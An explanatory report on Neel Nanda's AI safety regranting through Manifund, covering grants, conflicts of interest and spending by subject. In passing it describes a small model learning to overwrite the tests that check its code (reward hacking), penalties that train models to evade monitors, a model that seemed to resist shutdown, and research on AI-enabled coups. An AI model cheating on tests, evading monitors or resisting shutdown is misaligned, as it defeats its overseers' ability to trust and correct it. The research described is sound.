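In July 2025 Nanda gave $1,000 for a paper on implicit planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to prepare for a later one, such as a rhyme. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which Nanda co-authored, proposes ways to measure this in rhyming verse and in answers to questions. He had also given $6,000 in May 2025 for a hallucination detector, a tool for spotting false statements that a model makes up. His Manifund ledger records only that grant's title and amount.

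The $7,900 grant of March 2026 went to Aria Wong for research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a loophole. Wong's environment gives a small model, Qwen3-4B, coding problems and a chance to overwrite the tests that check its answers. The model learns to cheat without being told to. Wong then compared several remedies, including penalising detected cheating, removing suspect examples, and inoculation prompting. *Steering RL Training* describes inoculation prompting as changing the training prompts to elicit the bad behaviour and put it in a different context.

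The grant repaid Wong for finished work. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* lists $7,909 in computing costs from November and December 2025, mostly for renting processors. Michael Clark, a researcher, commented that he uses the code, that its results replicate, and that it speeds up his experiments. Two papers appear to extend the project. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical conversation in which flattery earns part of the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a third environment, for writing biographies, and addresses the risk that penalties train a model to evade the monitor.

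In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,200 to two of his own MATS scholars for two months' work each on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on unrelated text. For example, if a teacher model is instructed to love owls, a student trained on its writing about other things can come to prefer owls too. The resulting paper is probably the one by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy.

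The paper traces the effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations. In the two models Blank and colleagues studied, the teacher's instructions act much like one such vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. Instructions that don't behave like a single vector don't pass to the student. They also explain that the trait doesn't pass between different models because the vector leaves traces in the text that are specific to the model that wrote it. Nanda called the explanation satisfying in Manifund's *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning*, though he had supervised the work.

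The last two grants, from around August 2026, were $15,000 for "Interpretability research feb-jun" and $5,400 for "Interpretability research spring 2026". The Manifund ledger doesn't include either recipient's name. Judging by the titles, both grants paid for months that had already passed.

### Funding people he had trained

Nanda disclosed his ties to the recipients in public comments. Arcuschin and Janiak had been in his MATS training programme, and he managed Conmy, their mentor, at Google DeepMind. He joked that his own interest was in giving Conmy fewer outside distractions. He had also mentored Krzyzanowski and Wong, and called the grant to Wong a "mild conflict of interest". He called the conflict "obvious" for the subliminal learning grant.

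Manifund approved the grant to Arcuschin and Janiak on the principle that regrantors may fund people they know or have mentored, as long as they gain no significant private benefit. Nanda does not profit financially from these grants, but he is a co-author of the papers on unfaithful reasoning and implicit planning, and probably of the one on subliminal learning, and papers help a researcher's career. He had disclosed that he would not be involved in Arcuschin and Janiak's project, yet Arcuschin and colleagues list him as an author who gave advice and feedback. The merger with Krzyzanowski's project may explain this, since Nanda had said that he might be involved in that one.

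His main defence, which he repeated for several grants, is that he sets a higher bar for giving a project his time than for giving it money. This is a good reason to think he doesn't fund work he considers poor. But he may overrate work he has already spent months on, as people tend to do, and the money might still have done more elsewhere.

Personal knowledge is also much of the reason for having regrantors. Nanda had watched Arcuschin and Janiak work, so he could back a one-month project that a slower funder might not have considered until the month was over. Other regrantors also give to people close to them. Lauren Mangla, for example, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and disclosed on Manifund that her employer was developing new projects with it.

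One concern is that money keeps going to people already in the field. Before this grant, Arcuschin had received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, Janiak had received stipends from two other AI safety programmes, and MATS had paid each of them $4,800 for Nanda's training month. Conmy had received a grant in 2023 to work under Nanda. His path shows that people who are mentored can become mentors, but also how much depends on getting into this group. Good results from insiders don't resolve the concern, because equally able outsiders might have done as well with the same money.

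Nanda gave at least $40,100 to people he had taught or mentored: Arcuschin and Janiak, Krzyzanowski, Wong and the two subliminal learning scholars. That is almost half the money in these nine grants, but about 7% of everything he had given by November 2026. The case for relying on personal knowledge is strongest for the $11,000 grant, where a quick decision allowed an extra month of research. It is weaker for the $19,200 grant, which paid his own scholars for past work, because speed mattered less and another regrantor could have made the decision.

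## How much of the money went to interpretability, and what else did it fund?

By November 2026 Nanda had given between $125,200 and $176,300 to interpretability, or 21% to 30% of his total spending, depending on which grants count as interpretability. Before his second large deposit, in spring 2025, the share was 69% on a strict count and 84% on a broad one. Since then it has been 9% on the strict count and 16% on the broad one. About a third of all his spending was a single $200,000 grant to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should prepare for superintelligent AI.

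### The spending by subject

The table sorts every payment on Nanda's Manifund ledger by subject. The strict count covers only the first row, and the broad count adds the second.

| Subject | Grants | Before the second large deposit | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Sparse autoencoders (three grants), unfaithful reasoning; later TransformerLens, SAELens, implicit planning, two workshops, two grants titled "Interpretability research" | $81,000 (69%) | $44,200 (9%) |
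| Borderline | Gradient routing, unfaithfulness dataset; later hallucination detector, subliminal learning, reward hacking | $18,047 (15%) | $33,100 (7%) |
| AI strategy and forecasting | A project on the trajectory of AI; later Forethought, the AI 2027 team | $5,000 (4%) | $205,000 (44%) |
| Writing and public communication | Asterisk fellowship, a TikTok channel, AI Digest, free books | $0 | $73,501 (16%) |
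| Philanthropic advising | Two payments | $0 | $50,000 (11%) |
| Evaluation and oversight of AI | Inspect Evals, Bayesian modelling, Transluce | $0 | $48,203 (10%) |
| Surveys and local groups | Shallow review of AI safety, a group in Warsaw | $13,124 (11%) | $0 |
| Other | Nine gifts of $50 or $100; later *Systems that "give a damn"*, research on scams, Seer | $500 (under 1%) | $15,719 (3%) |
| **Total** | | **$117,671** | **$469,723** |

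The workshops were the First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision and the First Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025, which received $1,500 each.

Some projects are hard to classify. Gradient routing is a way of training models rather than explaining them. The subliminal learning project fits better in the first row, since the paper that probably came from it explains the effect by a vector in the model's activations. However, the strict count includes $11,000 for the project on unfaithful reasoning, which began as interpretability but spent most of its month on a new dataset.

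Taggart's $55,000 grant for sparse autoencoders makes up most of the early interpretability money, and Forethought's $200,000 grant makes up much of the later total. Without these two grants, the strict share still falls from 41% in the early period to 16% in the later one, and the broad share falls from 70% to 29%. The shift away from interpretability is therefore real, but smaller than in the headline percentages.

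Nanda also kept making interpretability grants. On the strict count, he made four before the second large deposit and seven after it, though the later ones were mostly small. Since the Forethought grant of February 2026, interpretability's share on the broad count has risen again, to $47,500 of the $58,219 he has spent, but this comes from only a handful of grants, most of them for his own scholars or for work already done.

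### Nanda's change of view

Nanda's opinion of his own field changed in the same period. He had once hoped that researchers could fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what models are thinking, and he saw interpretability as one useful tool among several. Wiblin summarised the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda also thought the field was probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

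He gave an example from his team's work in which a model solving maths problems had seemed to resist being shut down. The researchers began with the simplest method, reading its chain of thought, and found that it was confused about whether its user wanted it to finish the problems first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance disappeared. They ended the project there, without using any interpretability tools.

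*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists Nanda under "pragmatic interpretability", which means using lightweight tools on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

Nanda does not appear to have publicly linked this view to his grantmaking, though it would be a sensible reason to spend less on interpretability. The dates don't show whether the two are connected either. His first large grants outside interpretability came in April 2025, after his team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders in March but before the interview. In his comments on the large grants, he discusses the projects themselves. A bigger budget may also have led him to fund work in other areas.

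### Writers, advisers and evaluations

The largest of these grants after Forethought's was $60,000 in June 2025 for a blogging fellowship run by *Asterisk*, a quarterly magazine. Asterisk wanted people who know an area of AI well but aren't comfortable writing in public. It budgeted $40,000 for a contractor to run the programme and $30,000 for stipends. Austin Chen of Manifund gave the remaining $10,000. Asterisk's *AI Blogging Fellowship* describes six weeks of remote work at about ten hours a week, in which fellows get editing and weekly workshops and each finish three posts.

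Nanda had discussed the plans with Clara, the fellowship's organiser, and thought they were reasonable based on the online programmes he had run for his own MATS scholars. Several people he wanted to see write more had also expressed strong interest. He argued that the project had "fallen through the cracks" of existing funding, so he wasn't worried about adverse selection, the risk that a project still needs money because better-informed funders have turned it down. Asterisk, by contrast, said it wanted more donors because Open Philanthropy still paid for most of its programmes and it didn't want its writers to seem tied to one organisation.

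Speed made little difference to this grant, since *Asterisk Magazine* withdrew the full $70,000 in mid-2026, about a year after the donations, according to its Manifund account page.

Nanda paid $50,000 for philanthropic advising in two parts in April 2025, making it one of his four largest projects. Regranting is supposed to provide a public explanation, but neither his ledger nor Manifund's dashboard identifies the adviser or gives a reason for the spending.

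Nanda granted $19,703 to Inspect Evals in October 2025, and his reasons are public. Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests for AI models. It had more than 90 at the time, and its users include the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Arcadia Impact, which ran the collection, explains in *Inspect Evals* that it had asked the UK institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. The new contract covered only 1.2, so Arcadia sought $50,000 to fill the gap for three months.

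Ryan Kidd gave $20,000, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $10,000, and Nanda paid the rest. Nanda wrote that evaluations were not his field, but that open-source tools are often neglected and the endorsements suggested the team was doing good work. He agreed with Hobbhahn that a larger funder should take over in the long term. The collection is still active. In *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, lists itself as the current maintainer but does not identify who pays for the work.

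Nanda also relied on Hobbhahn for the $18,500 grant of April 2025, for computing. Laurence Aitchison of the University of Bristol and Desi Ivanova of the University of Oxford wanted better statistics for tests of language models. Test scores are often published without any measure of uncertainty. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

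For a score of 80%, this is about 8 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.8 points with 10,000, so a small lead on a short test may be due to chance.

Aitchison and Ivanova also wanted to identify the abilities that the scores depend on. A school maths problem, for example, requires a model to understand the wording and do the arithmetic. A model that is bad at arithmetic should do badly on every question that needs it, so patterns of success and failure across many questions can reveal separate abilities. They planned to estimate these abilities, and the uncertainty about them, with a Bayesian model, which starts from assumptions about likely values and updates them with data.

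In Manifund's *Bayesian modelling of LLM capabilities from evals*, Nanda wrote that he gave only the minimum because he relied largely on Hobbhahn's recommendation. He worried that people might not adopt such a technical method, that the data would be expensive, and that someone would have to label every question with the abilities it required. Aitchison replied that the model would infer the abilities from the data and that people would interpret them afterwards.

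In 2026 a reader asked on the same page whether the project had produced results, and no one has answered. A matching $18,500 later entered Nanda's account, so the money may have come back unspent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) published a paper on a related problem. They argue that the usual margins of error are much too small for tests with few questions, and provide software for Bayesian alternatives. Nothing in their summary connects the paper to the grant.

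### The shallow review of AI safety

In late 2024, Nanda granted $8,000 for a survey of the field, which Manifund has praised more than Nanda has. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech asked for money to update a list of current projects that he and a collaborator had compiled in 2023. He offered a basic update for $8,000, covering 80 hours of work, and a longer version for $17,000 that included a polished report for policymakers.

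Nanda funded the cheap, basic version. He thought a list of research areas and links was valuable to newcomers, but wasn't convinced that much had changed in a year. He expected this version to contain more errors, but thought readers would catch most of them in the comments.

Kidd added $1,000, Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 after reading about the project in a Manifund post, and other donors gave $12,000. According to Richardson, the finished survey received about half as many upvotes as the 2023 edition. The report for policymakers was never written, and the leftover money went towards the 2025 edition. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* mentions a more basic objection from a commenter who thought the length of such a list would fool people into believing the field had made a lot of progress.

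Richardson chose this as one of Manifund's three best examples of AI safety regranting, but noted that Nanda was less optimistic about it. Manifund used it to promote regranting again in 2026, writing that the publicity led Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, to "fund the rest". By Richardson's figures, however, most of the additional money came from other donors.

### Forethought and Manifund's own criteria

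Richardson looks for early-stage projects that need money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy might miss, and cases where a regrantor has special expertise. Manifund similarly described the 2025 programme as fast grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for young projects. Most of Nanda's grants are within or below that range, but the three above $50,000 account for more than half of the money.

In the same review, Austin Chen identified four features that the less suitable regrants had in common. Forethought's grant has at least two of them:

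- **A grant of $100,000 or more.** Nanda gave $200,000, about two thirds of what his account then held.
- **An established organisation that already has a lot of money.** Forethought was young, but it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months.
- **A single regrantor.** Five regrantors gave $365,000 between them. Ethan Perez of Anthropic gave $100,000, Alexandra Bates $50,000, Lauren Mangla $10,000 and Kidd $5,000. Nanda's share was 55%.
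- **An extremely busy regrantor.** Nanda runs a research team, and admitted that he was far behind on reading papers and had not engaged much with Forethought's work.

Chen added that such a grant is not necessarily bad. A well-funded group can sometimes use extra money better than a new one, and a regrantor can be right to spend the whole budget on one grant.

Nanda answered several of these concerns when he explained his grant on the page for Forethought's project, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*. He had asked Forethought to apply. He valued its attempt to identify questions about advanced AI that people are missing and work out how to prioritise them. He thought its research on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, had been somewhat influential, and he knew that important people at Anthropic and Google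 DeepMind thought highly of Forethought. He called his support "less a personal endorsement based on an inside view" and more a judgement that the grant was obviously reasonable.

He also asked why he, in particular, should make the grant. Grantmakers had told him that large donors were unlikely to fill the gap, although both Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy spoke well of Forethought. According to Forethought's own appeal, Coefficient Giving still recommended it to donors, but one of the main sources of money was closed to it because Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient's giving, had decided that Forethought did not fit its current preferences.

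Nanda did not think the grant was critical. Forethought wanted 18 months of reserves while growing fast, and he expected his money to make that growth more comfortable. But he thought it was good not to insist on being the donor of last resort. Chen had described a "game of chicken" in which every regrantor considers a project obviously good but waits for someone else to pay. Nanda added that he had found nothing better to fund, and that he expected Anthropic employees to start donating a lot, which made saving the money less attractive, though he called this a minor factor.

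This is a decent case for giving to Forethought, but a weaker one for giving through Nanda. He had little knowledge of his own to add and mostly relayed other people's praise, much of which Forethought had already published as testimonials. A donor could have given to Forethought directly. Going through Nanda wasn't justified by speed either, since the money moved two or three months after he posted his comment. Perez had a more direct reason, writing that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research.

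Nanda relied mainly on other people's judgement for Inspect Evals and the Bayesian project too. Together with Forethought, these grants total $238,203, or 41% of his spending.

It is hard to tell what the $200,000 changed. EA Forum's *Forethought* lists several 2026 articles, on subjects including the character AI systems should have and how AI could help people reason, but doesn't link any of them to this money. In autumn 2026 a commenter on the project page questioned Forethought's standards of evidence. One of its papers is about whether AI that improves its own software could set off runaway progress. The answer depends on whether a measure of the returns to research is above or below 1, and the paper's estimates for computer vision range from 0.8 to 2.4. The commenter asked for an outcome that outsiders could check and that would show the research was working. No reply has appeared on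 the project page.

Forethought has used the grant to raise more money. Its *Donate* page quotes Nanda as saying he thinks Forethought "does great work". The page notes that the quote is part of a longer comment, but leaves out his caveat about the inside view.

### Manifund's assessment of Nanda

In its 2026 post praising Nanda's mentoring and connections, Manifund calls him "a great regrantor". The praise fits his early interpretability grants better than the later ones that took most of the money. Manifund also had a reason to praise him, since the post was part of its fundraising. In the same post, Manifund says it is happy with every past regrantor, with one possible exception that appears to be a joke, so the compliment does little to set Nanda apart.

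Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* is more selective, presenting six early successes chosen with the help of a ranking by Anthropic's Claude. None of them is Nanda's, but all six date from July 2023 to August 2024, when he made only his first few grants.
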